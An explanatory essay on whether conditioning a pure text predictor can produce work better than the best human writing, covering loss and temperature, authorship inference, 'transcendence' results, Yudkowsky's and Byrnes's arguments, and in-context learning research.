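# Can prompting a text predictor produce work better than the best human writing?

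## What a text predictor is, and what "better than the best human text" could mean

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of human writing, including encyclopedias, physics papers and forum arguments. Anyone can then give the model an opening to continue. If the opening looks like the first page of a paper by the best physicist alive, the likeliest continuation is presumably more of that paper. Much of the training text is mediocre and a little is superb, and it is not obvious whether the continuation can be better than the best of it.

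The answer matters for AI safety because Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, proposed getting useful work out of a model by choosing the text it continues. They thought this was safer than training the model as an agent that pursues goals. They argued that prediction is a simple objective, so training is more likely to produce a model that only predicts. But this safe method is nearly useless if the continuations are never better than an average forum post.

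### What the training rewards

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example of a model with a four-word vocabulary. Given the words "So long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one of these words at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. If the program draws "all", the model then assigns 0.77 to "the". Real models assign probabilities to many thousands of tokens, which are words or parts of words.

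In training, the next token is already known, so the model's prediction can be scored by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. With natural logarithms, the loss for the model above is 0.82 if "all" comes next and 2.53 if "that" does. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. If the text runs "all the", the two losses are 0.82 and 0.26, their average is 0.54, and the perplexity is *e* to the power 0.54, or about 1.7. This means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.7 equally likely tokens.

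This penalty does not depend on whether the text is true or well written. Suppose four in five writers finish a sentence with the same wrong date, and the rest give the right one. A model minimizes its average loss by assigning a probability of 0.8 to the wrong date and 0.2 to the right one. If it assigned all its probability to the right date, its loss would be infinite each time the wrong one appeared.

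This first stage produces a base model. Given a quiz question, a base model may answer it or add four more quiz questions, since human text contains both patterns. Jurafsky and Martin describe three further stages, together called post-training. Instruction tuning uses requests paired with good responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses in which a person or another model has chosen the one they prefer. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, departs furthest from prediction. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 20 out of 100 attempts because the people who wrote its training text succeeded about that often. Reinforcement learning can keep rewarding successful attempts until the model succeeds in 90, without using human text as the target.

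The chatbots most people use have gone through post-training, so their performance is weak evidence of what a text predictor can do with only a well-chosen opening. How weak that evidence is depends on what post-training does. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that it mainly refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many that a base model can already simulate, though they are unsure how complete that account is.

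Temperature is a sampling setting that doesn't change the trained network. The network produces a raw score for each token, and the program divides the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with four words, the probability of "all" is 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, where sampling almost always picks the most likely word. At temperature 10, the four words are nearly equally likely.

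### Conditioning as inference about the author

Conditioning a model means fixing some text, or some other observation, and sampling from the model's predictions of what goes with it. Prompting is the main case. Hubinger and colleagues also count some kinds of fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, but the dispute over prompting concerns the narrower sense that excludes fine-tuning. The fixed text sets a topic and is also evidence about where the text came from.

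Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, showed this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each article had a single author and no label. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, each containing ten propositions. From the network's internal state at the fifth token of new articles, a linear classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy. The state also affected the output. When Andreas started the network from the average state for the first type of author, it produced that type's propositions 89% of the time. Andreas points out that real language models still contradict themselves within a document, which they wouldn't do if they had cleanly inferred the author.

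The author's type in this toy world is a latent cause, an unobserved fact that shaped the text. Other latent causes include an author's skill and the result of an experiment that a paper reports. Hubinger and colleagues describe conditioning as "back inference", in which the predictor infers the states of the world most likely to have produced the observed text, then uses them to predict the continuation. In their example, a discovery of buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow strongly implies that the treasure was in the ground yesterday. This is a way to think about what a good predictor's output should look like. In the comments on the online version of their paper, a co-author told a reader not to expect the network to literally run any such procedure.

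An invented case puts numbers on the idea. Experts wrote 1% of the texts relevant to some kind of question, and they are right 80% of the time. Other people wrote the remaining 99% and are right 20% of the time. If the prompt gives no hint of who is writing, a perfect predictor answers correctly 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 20.6% of the time. Now add a phrase that is 50 times likelier to come from an expert than from anyone else. By Bayes' rule the odds on an expert go from 1 to 99 up to 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%, and expected accuracy rises to about 40%. More phrases of the same strength, each independent of the others once the type of author is given, have this effect:

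| Expert-like phrases in the prompt | Probability that the author is an expert | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20.6% |
| 1 | 33.6% | 40.1% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 77.7% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 79.95% |

The predictor's accuracy equals 0.2 + 0.6*q*, where *q* is the probability it assigns to the author being an expert. Adding credentials to the prompt can raise accuracy toward 80%, the expert's own accuracy, but not past it, because *q* cannot exceed 1.

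*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a model that exactly reproduces the average of its sources cannot score higher than the best of them, because an average never exceeds the largest value in it. The proof assumes that all the sources face the same questions and that each is equally likely to be the one answering. The result also holds for unequal shares, like the 1% and 99% above, as long as they stay the same from question to question. The proof also assumes sampling at temperature 1; at low temperatures, a model can sometimes beat all its sources.

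The factor of 50 in the invented case is generous, because a prompt can only condition on an observation, not on the fact behind it, as Hubinger and colleagues stress. Typing "New York Times" above an article conditions on those words being there, which is weaker than conditioning on the article having appeared on the newspaper's website. A line saying that an expert wrote the following answer has the same weakness, because all sorts of people write such lines. If experts are only twice as likely as others to write it, the line raises the probability of an expert from 1% to 2%, and accuracy from 20.6% to 21.2%. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) hypothesizes that models infer from context whether a text comes from a truthful type of author, which they can do only if truthful authors' texts share features that set them apart. The same presumably applies to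 experts.

### Five levels that "the best human" can mean

In the invented case, "the best human" can only mean the 80% expert. In real collections of text it can mean several things, and people who argue about a human ceiling often mean different ones. At least five levels need separate names.

1. The typical author, whose level a perfect predictor roughly matches when the prompt carries no sign of skill.
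2. The best single author, scored over all the questions.
3. The best author on each question, who may be a different person every time.
4. The best that a group could do given time. Hubinger and colleagues call this "max human": what a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable period, for example five years.
5. Anything beyond that.

The second and third differ as soon as authors specialise. Suppose an exam is half cryptography and half international law. A cryptographer scores 80% on the cryptography and 20% on the law, for 50% overall. A lawyer scores 20% on the cryptography and 80% on the law, which is also 50% overall. A model that continues the cryptography questions as the cryptographer would and the law questions as the lawyer would scores 80%. It beats the best single author by 30 percentage points, although the cryptographer or the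 lawyer could have given each of its answers.

The model gets this advantage only if people write mostly about what they know. If both specialists wrote equally often on both subjects, the model would average them and score 50%, as the result of Zhang and colleagues requires. If each specialist wrote nine in ten of the texts on their own subject, it would score 74%. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model trained on two authors can beat both only if the author who writes more often on a question also tends to be the better one on it.

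Zhang and colleagues coined the word "transcendence" for when a model's average score is higher than that of every expert who produced its training data. This is the second level on the scale, and a model can reach it while staying well short of the fourth.

Abreu and colleagues distinguish a further case, in which a model combines what different authors knew to give an answer that no single author could have given. They compare this to a cryptographer and a lawyer working out together whether an embargo on algorithms would be legal. People might also be able to reach that answer, since the two specialists could have worked together. Such an answer is above the third level but may well be below the fourth.

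The fourth level, max human, describes work that mostly does not exist. Few problems have ever had a group of brilliant people spend five undisturbed years on them and write up the result. A model at this level could therefore write better text than any on record and still do nothing that people could not have done. Treating "better than the best human text" and "superhuman" as synonyms obscures this difference. It can also make two people seem to disagree when they may only be discussing different levels. Someone impressed by a chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well is thinking of the third level, while someone who doubts that prediction will ever yield physics that people could not have found is talking about the fifth.

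Every comparison of this kind also needs a score. Zhang and colleagues define theirs using a reward for each question-answer pair, and they tested the idea on chess, where ratings show who is better. For an essay or a research plan, the ranking of authors depends on the judge, so how clearly we can define the "best single author" depends on how clear the judging is.

### Ability, prompting and recognition

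For prompting to yield work at any given level of quality, the model must be able to produce it, some prompt must bring that ability out, and the user must be able to recognise the result.

In the invented case, the predictor can imitate an expert from the start, yet with a bare prompt it is right 21% of the time. A poor answer to a plain question is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the ability. Getting a model to show an ability it already has is called elicitation, and Hubinger and colleagues state as a requirement of their method that the model must have the capability to begin with. It can be hard to tell whether a model lacks an ability or the prompt failed to elicit it. Hubinger and colleagues mention an informal trial with davinci, a base model from the GPT-3 family, in which they wanted a serious attempt at solving the alignment problem, that is, at making AI systems reliably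 do what people intend. It seemed harder to get a serious attempt from davinci than from its post-trained relatives, and presenting the text as a technical report from a research group did not seem to help. Davinci may have been incapable of a better attempt, or the prompt may have been wrong.

A predictor's ability is worth more to a user who can recognise a right answer. If the predictor from the invented case has the same 40% chance of being right on every question, and we draw ten independent answers to each, at least one of the ten will be right 99.4% of the time. Researchers call this measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. A user who cannot tell which answers are right still gets only 40%, while one who can gets 99.4%, well past the 80% ceiling, because the user's judgement adds something that no single draw contains.

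Some answers are much easier to check than others. Anyone with a computer can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them. Checking a proposed answer to an open research question can take as much skill as finding one, and it gets harder as the work rises above the reader's own level. Hubinger and colleagues borrow an example of a similar problem from Christiano and colleagues, in which a model predicts what a security camera will show in a vault containing a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens, the camera can show exactly the same image as if the diamond were still there. A text predictor likewise produces the text that would appear, and a reader who cannot follow the argument may be unable to tell a sound proof from a persuasive but mistaken one.

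## The view that predicting human text has no human ceiling

In the invented case of the experts, accuracy could not pass 80% because the answers depended only on the author's skill. Real text also depends on other things. A doctor's report on a patient depends partly on the patient's blood, so a model that predicts the report well has to predict something about the blood. Some people conclude that a text predictor could become more capable than anyone who wrote its training data.

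The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this case in a much-cited post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He was answering people who thought that a model trained on human writing, such as one of OpenAI's language models (the GPT series), could not exceed human intelligence. One reader of the post had heard this from skilled Google engineers, who said that even a huge network would have this limit because the internet is only as intelligent as people are.

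### How the argument works

The argument starts from the premise that text depends on hidden causes, many of them outside the author's head. Yudkowsky credits the short version to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produce it. Cleo Nardo, in *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, suggests imagining that the whole universe wrote the internet, and that humans are just the parts of the universe that touch the keyboard.

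The next premise is that modelling those causes lowers the loss. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a medical report. A patient becomes confused and starts to tremble on the third day in hospital, and the report continues, "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". The doctor could copy the next word from a test result, but the model has to predict it. If the model gives 70% to "elevated" and 20% to "normal", and the next word is "normal", its loss on that word is 1.61, and training adjusts the weights slightly in a direction that would have made "normal" more likely.

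A better understanding of medicine would lower the model's loss here. Suppose that ammonia is elevated in 70% of patients with these symptoms and normal in the rest. A model that predicts from these percentages alone has an average loss of 0.61 on the word. Now suppose that something earlier in the record separates the patients into two groups. Two thirds are in a group where 95% have elevated ammonia, and the rest are in a group where 20% do. A model that uses this clue has an average loss of 0.30. The reduction is the same whether every doctor knows about the clue or none does, because the loss depends only on the probability that the model gave to the word that occurred.

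The argument also depends on some of the causes being beyond what any author could work out. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the same website, gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who repeatedly recorded the position of Mars in the late 1500s without finding the laws of planetary motion. A model that had read nothing written after 1601 and had never heard of Brahe would predict his journal entries better if it could work out when Mars would appear to turn around and move backwards across the sky, which Brahe only had to watch. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives a medical example in which doctors write careful case histories of a new disease that none of them understands. A model that formed a correct theory of the disease would predict the histories better than the doctors could.

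If the premises hold, training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. A model that understood the planets exactly as well as Brahe did would still be penalized on every entry in his astronomical records that surprised him.

### What the examples show

Yudkowsky's post consists mostly of examples, and they support different conclusions. In one, a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. Whoever made the page only had to choose the primes and multiply them, which a computer does almost instantly. The model sees the product first and has to find the factors, and nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to do this with large numbers. If the primes have 300 digits each, a model that cannot factor has to guess about 300 digits, each with a one in ten chance of being right, for a total loss of about 690. (The second prime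 then follows by division.) A model that could factor would have a loss near zero, though Yudkowsky says GPT models won't manage this for primes of any significant size. The example shows that predicting a text can take much more ability than writing it, which is all Yudkowsky meant it to show. The difficulty comes entirely from the order in which the text presents the facts, since the model would only have to multiply if the page gave the primes first.

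The results sections of scientific papers support the view much better than the primes do. Predicting them is closer to something people want, and a commenter on Nardo's post observed that if humans could predict the results, they would not have needed to run the experiments. Unlike factoring, the task also allows partial success. A model that knows slightly more chemistry makes slightly better guesses about chemical experiments, so training can reward improvement at every level of knowledge. The example is weaker in one respect, because a paper's abstract usually gives away the main finding, so some of the prediction is just careful reading.

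In another example, Yudkowsky imagines that someone asks you to make up random words, and you say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." A listener who hears the first three words, and has perhaps read everything you ever posted, gives a 20% probability to "mongo" coming next. This listener could play you convincingly on stage, but Yudkowsky argues that this wouldn't mean they were only as clever as you. Similarly, an actress who knows you well enough to predict your mistakes can perform them without being prone to them herself.

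Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a comment on the post that this example did more harm than good. He wrote that a mind that could predict "mongo" would be in the realm of "weird and incomprehensible Gods", and that any predictor with limited resources would use them elsewhere. Copying the process that produces someone's systematic errors is often the way to predict them with the least computation, and random errors are nearly impossible to predict. He seems right about what networks will learn, but the logical point still holds, because the listener's ability and the speaker's ability are different things even if no such listener ever exists.

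Yudkowsky also points out that people spend hours or days on much of what they publish, while the network has to predict each token in a fixed number of steps, one for each of its layers. It gets no extra steps per token for a rap battle that took an hour to write. (Kulveit replied that some people improvise rap.) The example shows that a predictor may need to be quicker than the author, but it is just as good a reason to expect the predictor to fail. *Process vs. Product* uses a similar observation to argue against rapid progress. It says that developers show models finished books and never the writing and editing that went into them, so the models are poorly suited to work that takes exploration and revision.

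Nardo's example is the only one in which the superhuman ability would appear directly in the model's answers. Stockfish is a chess program that plays far better than any human, and people have copied many of its games onto the internet. A model that predicted those games well would have to find the moves Stockfish would play, even though a person typed them in. You could give it the opening moves under a heading that identifies both players as Stockfish, make whatever move it predicts, and beat the world champion.

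This works because the author, Stockfish, is already superhuman. It is compatible with the ceiling that Zhang and colleagues proved, since Stockfish is one of the sources. The example shows that humans did not write all the text, but it gives no reason to expect superhuman answers in fields such as physics, where the internet has no work by an equivalent of Stockfish.

### Learning from all the authors at once

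*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, makes a claim that does cover those fields. It says that the most a model can learn from a dataset is set by all the examples together, not by the most capable one. The limit is "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", meaning everything the examples jointly reveal about which things tend to go together.

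Suppose that a thousand doctors each write up two patients with the same rare disease, and that patients already taking some common drug recover sooner. No doctor could tell this from two patients, but the pattern may be obvious in two thousand reports, and a model that picks it up will better predict which reports end in recovery. The pattern's existence doesn't depend on how good the best doctor is. Janus added that the knowledge may not be easy to extract.

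A network could also lower its loss by learning about writers, without learning much about the world. *Implications of Predicting the Next Token* (2026) considers two main possibilities. The network may mainly model human authors, which would be good enough for most web pages, or it may model whatever processes in the world lead to text, including authors. The essay leans toward the second, because language models do a reasonable job of continuing the output of Python interpreters and Unix shells, which have no author to imitate. This is some evidence that networks don't model all text as the work of a human author, but it isn't evidence of superhuman ability, because a patient programmer can work out by hand what a short Python program will print.

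### Is the task "harder than being an actual human"?

Yudkowsky ended his post with the stronger claim that GPT's training task is harder than being an actual human, which he called "naked mathematical truth". He inferred that it would be surprising if GPT models ended up thinking the way humans do.

Kulveit agreed that predicting text does not cap out at human intelligence, but thought this comparison was wrong. He argued that human brains work partly by predicting their own sensory inputs, and that this task has no upper limit either. A friend of his had analysed Large Hadron Collider data for the paper announcing the Higgs boson, which requires a human brain to have a predictive model of enormous numbers of particle collisions. With unlimited resources, he argued, predicting what reaches your eyes and predicting the internet both require understanding everything there is to understand.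 *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 essay by Scott Alexander, draws on the same theory of the brain and calls the parallel close but not exact.

Kulveit thinks comparing the difficulty of two tasks only makes sense at a specified level of performance. People wouldn't predict text as well as GPT-4 does, and GPT-4 wouldn't live a human life as well as people do, so neither task is harder overall. Similarly, a phone can store a random 50,000-digit number, which no human can do, but people don't conclude from this that phones are smarter than humans.

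Yudkowsky replied that he had only been answering the argument that imitating human text can't make a model smarter than the text. By "harder" he meant that being an actual human is not enough to do GPT's task. Readers were still arguing about this when they reviewed *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* the following year. Kulveit maintained that the conclusion was correct but the step leading to it was invalid. A defender answered that the post was about whether the loss keeps rewarding improvement once a model matches a human. Another said the claim was true of practically all tasks, including playing chess and computing the digits of pi, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he had intended this reading.

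On that reading he is right, and the claim is modest. Being better than a human would help with almost any task, including predicting text, so its usefulness there doesn't show how good a particular network will be. The claim also doesn't support his inference that GPT models think unlike humans, which would need evidence about the networks themselves.

One reviewer added that the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, because developers were adding synthetic data and post-training. That is true of commercial chatbots, but it matters less for proposals like Hubinger and colleagues', whose supposed safety depends on the model being little more than a predictor.

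### From what the loss rewards to what training finds

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, used an invented game to show that a system trained on a very hard task need not become very capable. The system plays rock paper scissors and sees its opponent's move in encrypted form before each round. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a system that wins a third of its games after training is just guessing. It never came close to breaking the encryption, even though training would have rewarded it for doing so.

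Whether training produces a rewarded ability depends partly on whether the ability can be learned gradually, with partial progress improving predictions. Training changes the weights in small steps, and a network with a tenth of a method for factoring 600-digit numbers would predict the factors no better than a network with none of it, so training would not reinforce the partial method. Medical knowledge can be learned gradually, because each additional fact about the liver, for example, improves some predictions a little.

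It also depends on what else the network could be learning. The loss counts every token alike, as a comment under Yudkowsky's post illustrates with a sentence that begins "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A person testing the model cares whether it says Kenya, but in training the word "capital" counts just as much. In the ammonia test, the clue reduced the loss by 0.31. If one token in a million is of this kind, the reduction averaged over all tokens is 0.00000031. An improvement of only 0.001 on one token in ten reduces the average loss by 0.0001, over 300 times more. A network of limited size would therefore do better to use its capacity on the common tokens. Bigger networks trained for longer should learn rarer and subtler patterns, so the view is more plausible for the limit of training than for any given model.

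A network can also lower its loss by memorising text. If the same list of primes appears on many web pages, the network can learn to predict that list by storing it, without learning anything about factoring.

The evidence from real systems is mixed. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a note that language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. This weakens their Brahe example, which describes nearly the same experiment. They cite AlphaGo in favour of the view. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, trained on a large library of human Go games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but it also played many games against itself with the goal of winning. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and passed the top human players after three days. These systems show that a neural network can exceed human ability at Go, but they leave open whether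 predicting human moves would have been enough.

The people who hold the view mostly concede this gap. Nardo allows that GPT's architecture may be incapable of containing a good chess engine, and claims only that the human origin of the text does not rule one out. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they don't know whether language models will learn enough to automate science. One critic objected that near-perfect prediction is only interesting if networks of realistic size, with a realistic amount of data, could plausibly get close to it. Anyone who says they will does bear the burden of proof. But showing that near-perfect prediction is out of reach would not show that prediction can't exceed human level, since a model could beat every doctor at predicting case histories and still be hopeless at factoring.

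### Following human steps, or predicting them from outside

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that GPT is best thought of as a predictor and would become much smarter than a human in the limit. He raised the separate question, which the loss does not settle, of whether the model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would write or by predicting it.

Christiano suggested comparing two prompts. One asks the model to predict how a news story turns out. The other asks it to predict the words of a person reasoning step by step about how the story will turn out. If the second gives better forecasts, then a significant part of the model's ability comes from having copied useful human reasoning steps, which lead it to correct conclusions for the same reason they work for people. He thought each prompt would do better in some respects. The model has a lot of tacit knowledge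 about news stories that people lack, which helps it predict the outcome directly. He expected imitating human steps to be more useful for most economically valuable work. A sufficiently powerful predictor would not need to follow human reasoning, but he expected AI to transform the world well before that point, so researchers would have to settle the question by looking at actual models.

How the model predicts text affects what a user could get by prompting. A model that follows human steps may do so faster and with fewer mistakes, which Yudkowsky and Soares count as one way for a student to exceed a teacher, but its methods are still human. Ability that comes from predicting people and events from the outside could go further, and it would show up in the probabilities the model gives to outcomes. To use that ability, a user would describe an experiment up to the words "we found that" and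 let the model continue. The user would not necessarily get an explanation of the result, because the model writes only the explanation that such a paper would have contained.

A commenter called titotal imagined training a very advanced GPT to predict the moves in every human chess game, except those in which somebody cheated with a computer. The model might predict Magnus Carlsen's moves brilliantly, but Stockfish would still crush it, because the model would play the moves Carlsen would play. Tom Shlomi answered that text often gives the outcome before the events that led to it. If each game in the training data starts with the result, you can prompt the model with a win for White, and a good enough predictor should play White at a superhuman level.

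Shlomi is right that this raises the standard of play, but a small calculation suggests it may not raise it by much. Suppose that in some position 90% of players choose a move that wins half the time, and 10% choose a better move that wins 60% of the time. Just under 12% of the games that White won contain the better move, so a perfect predictor given "White wins" at the top of the page will play it about 12% of the time instead of 10%. The heading helps again on every later move, but each time it only shifts the odds among moves that people make.

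The same thing can happen with scientific text. Suppose a model could predict the result of a physicist's experiment. The best continuation of the methods section in the finished paper would be the true result. But if the prompt is the opening of the grant application the physicist wrote a year earlier, the best continuation is the result the physicist was hoping for, even if the model can predict that the experiment will turn out differently.

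## The view that a model of human text stays near human level

People who expect text predictors to stay near human level often start from cases like the grant application, where the model's ability doesn't show in what it writes. They have four main arguments, and answering one doesn't answer the others.

### Ability that never reaches the output

The first argument is that a model of human text would write no better than people on average, even if training gave it superhuman ability. Suppose training produces a perfect predictor. Given any opening, it produces each continuation as often as people would. If 30% of the people who begin a proof in a certain way make a mistake in the third line, 30% of the model's proofs with that opening contain the same mistake. The model's proofs would therefore get the same marks on average as the human ones. Predicting who makes which mistake may take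 extraordinary ability, but that ability doesn't improve the proofs.

The argument came up under an online post about extrapolating the performance of future GPT models. A reader asked how a model trained on human writing could become more intelligent than the people who wrote it. Someone answered by comparing the model to an image classifier trained on labels that people had chosen. Such a classifier can be cheaper and more consistent than people. If people make different mistakes, the most popular label is also better than a random person's label. But the classifier can't become vastly better than people at recognising images.

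According to the same answer, there is no reason why modelling the internet couldn't produce latent superhuman ability, which the network has but doesn't show. Further training with rewards could then teach the model to use that ability in ways that people wouldn't. On this account, the ceiling applies only to conditioning, and a language model with further training could pass it.

The argument is weaker where the text records something other than a person's judgement. In the earlier ammonia example, 70% of the patients have elevated ammonia, and a clue in the record makes the result easier to predict. Suppose no doctor knows about the clue, and every doctor writes down a guess of "elevated" before the test. These guesses are right 70% of the time. A perfect predictor that continues the record at the point of the guess also writes "elevated", so it is no more accurate than the doctors. If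 the user leaves out the guess and starts the sentence that reports the test result, the model's most probable word is right 90% of the time, and a word drawn at random from its probabilities is right 83% of the time. Either way, the user gets better medical predictions than the doctors made, without any further training of the model.

This works for measurements and other outcomes that people copy down. It doesn't obviously work for a proof or a research plan, where a person has to think of every word. In those cases, the argument seems right about a perfect predictor sampled at temperature 1, for the same reason that a plain mixture of authors can't beat its best author.

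### Imitating a person and imitating years of learning

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made the second argument, about frozen models, whose weights no longer change, in March 2026. Byrnes thinks such a model can imitate an ordinary person, Joe, both as he is today and after a month of studying introductory category theory. But Byrnes doesn't think it can imitate how Joe learns, at least not well enough to imitate someone who spends years building a field that isn't in the training data.

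His main example is a deep Q-network, a type of program that learned to play Atari games in 2013. For each position in the game, the network estimates how many points each possible move will eventually bring. Suppose it values a move at 5 points. The move scores 1 point, and the network values the best move in the next position at 6. If the program discounts future points by 1%, the new target is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, so it adjusts the network's weights to bring the estimate of 5 closer to 6.94. This method is called temporal-difference learning. By repeating it a huge number of times, the program can go from random moves to skilful play without examples of expert play.

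Byrnes imagines training a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next move in a record of a deep Q-network learning the game Breakout over a million steps. He then imagines freezing the transformer and letting it play by making whatever move it predicts. He says it wouldn't keep improving over the next ten million moves to the point of playing far better than the deep Q-network ever did in the record, even if its context window (the amount of input it can take into account at once) held all ten million moves.

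An ideal learner on unlimited hardware would succeed. Byrnes has in mind Solomonoff induction, an ideal mathematical method that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data. One of those programs is the deep Q-network, including its rule for updating the weights. With enough data, the ideal learner would settle on that program, and its copy would keep learning as the original does.

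Training a transformer searches a much smaller space, and can only find the transformer with fixed weights that comes closest to the deep Q-network's behaviour. That transformer would have to hold in its temporary activations everything that the Q-network stores by changing its weights over millions of steps. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it, which is no longer imitating it. He agrees with Yudkowsky about what perfect prediction would involve, but doubts that a real transformer could come close to it on this kind of sequence.

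He thinks neither prompting nor reinforcement learning can teach a frozen model to learn in this way. If he is right, the limit applies to every language model with fixed weights. But he doesn't conclude that language models are stupid, or that they can't scale to superintelligence.

The argument still allows for a lot of excellent work. Byrnes himself thinks that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do a full day's programming task without learning anything new. Much good research may also require no new learning, because it combines existing ideas. His argument is a bigger problem for max human, because brilliant people can learn a great deal in five years.

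### Evidence from models that imitate learners

In-context learning means getting better at a task using material in the prompt, while the weights stay fixed. Byrnes accepts that it can imitate a small number of weight updates, so the dispute is about how much more it can do.

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tried something close to his thought experiment. They recorded the histories of a reinforcement learning algorithm as it learned, and trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. This method, algorithm distillation, is meant to let the transformer improve at new tasks by itself, with its weights frozen. *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper* disputes that the experiments showed such improvement, and suggests that the transformer may just have copied earlier attempts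 that went well.

Byrnes is even more critical of the research that followed. He argues that someone who watches a friend spend an hour discovering a monster's weak point, and then kills the monster in five minutes, has learned how to kill the monster but not how to discover weak points. He suggested cutting off the training histories well before the original algorithm has finished improving, to test whether the transformer goes on to beat the best play in those histories.

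Two papers from autumn 2026 make the question more precise. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derived what a perfect imitator would do. Write *x* for the history so far, *a* for an action and *M* for a possible task. The imitator's probability of taking action *a* is

P(*a* | *x*) = Σ P(*M* | *x*) × P(*a* | *x*, *M*)

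where the sum runs over the tasks. In words, the imitator infers which task it is facing and then acts as the original algorithm would on that task. But the original algorithm chooses its actions using only the history, so the last term is the same for every task, and the whole sum reduces to the original algorithm. A perfect imitator would therefore keep improving for as long as the original does, and would do no better than it.

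The experiments fit this view. In one, a model had 100 attempts to find which of several options gave the highest reward, with a run of meaningless steps halfway through. Ma and colleagues gave their model a compressed memory and trained it with interruptions of 50 steps. It still matched the original algorithm when they lengthened the interruption to 200 steps, while an ordinary transformer with a long context window did much worse. In a maze with a hidden key and door, the original algorithm did poorly, which limited the models trained to imitate it.

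Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, proved that a frozen transformer can follow any of a broad class of learning algorithms, as closely as desired, for a fixed number of turns. In their construction, the number of layers can grow in proportion to the number of turns, which is practical for ten turns but not for a million. A better construction might need fewer layers.

They also trained transformers to copy three algorithms on small tasks. All three copies were close, but on longer runs the copy of Q-learning, a simpler relative of Byrnes's example, got worse by more than the others. This is probably because the other two algorithms mostly add up evidence, which a network can do in any order, while each new estimate in Q-learning builds on earlier ones. The result supports Byrnes's view that a frozen model can't build on earlier learning for long, but only weakly, because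 the tasks were tiny.

Language models may also learn learning rules without anyone training them on such histories. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) found signs of temporal-difference learning inside Llama 3 70B as it worked on reinforcement learning problems in its prompt. But a model can only learn patterns of learning that its training data contain. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) warns that if the task never changes in the training histories, a model may learn to keep relying on whatever worked before. Human writing is probably a poor source of learning histories, because people mostly publish their conclusions.

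In practice, a model might not need to learn as people do. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that models which write notes for themselves will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, although Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up old, irrelevant notes. Notes help only if the model can use unfamiliar material. *CL-bench* (2026) tests this with 1,899 tasks that require new knowledge from documents in the prompt. In February 2026 the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. That model had gone through post-training, and newer models may do much better.

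The most direct way around Byrnes's argument is to let the model's weights change. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of fine-tuning that aims to teach a model new skills from demonstrations without damaging its old ones. Byrnes accepts that a system that keeps updating its own weights is a real learner, though he doubts that language models could invent useful new concepts this way on their own. Anyone who makes this reply accepts his point about prompting, because a model that keeps training on its own experience is no longer the fixed predictor that Hubinger and colleagues hoped would be safe.

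### Limited computation for each token

The third argument builds on Yudkowsky's point that a network gets a fixed number of steps for each token, however long the author thought about that token. A network with 100 layers can do at most 100 steps in sequence before producing a token. A longer prompt doesn't raise this limit, because the network processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, and information only moves from lower layers to higher ones.

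Writing out its reasoning lets a model do more steps in sequence. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so a conclusion reached in the last layer can go back into the first. At up to 100 steps per token, a model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers can do up to 100,000 steps in sequence. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) cites proofs that transformers can compute more when they write out their reasoning. It also cites results showing that models can learn some problems with many steps only if the training text spells out the steps.

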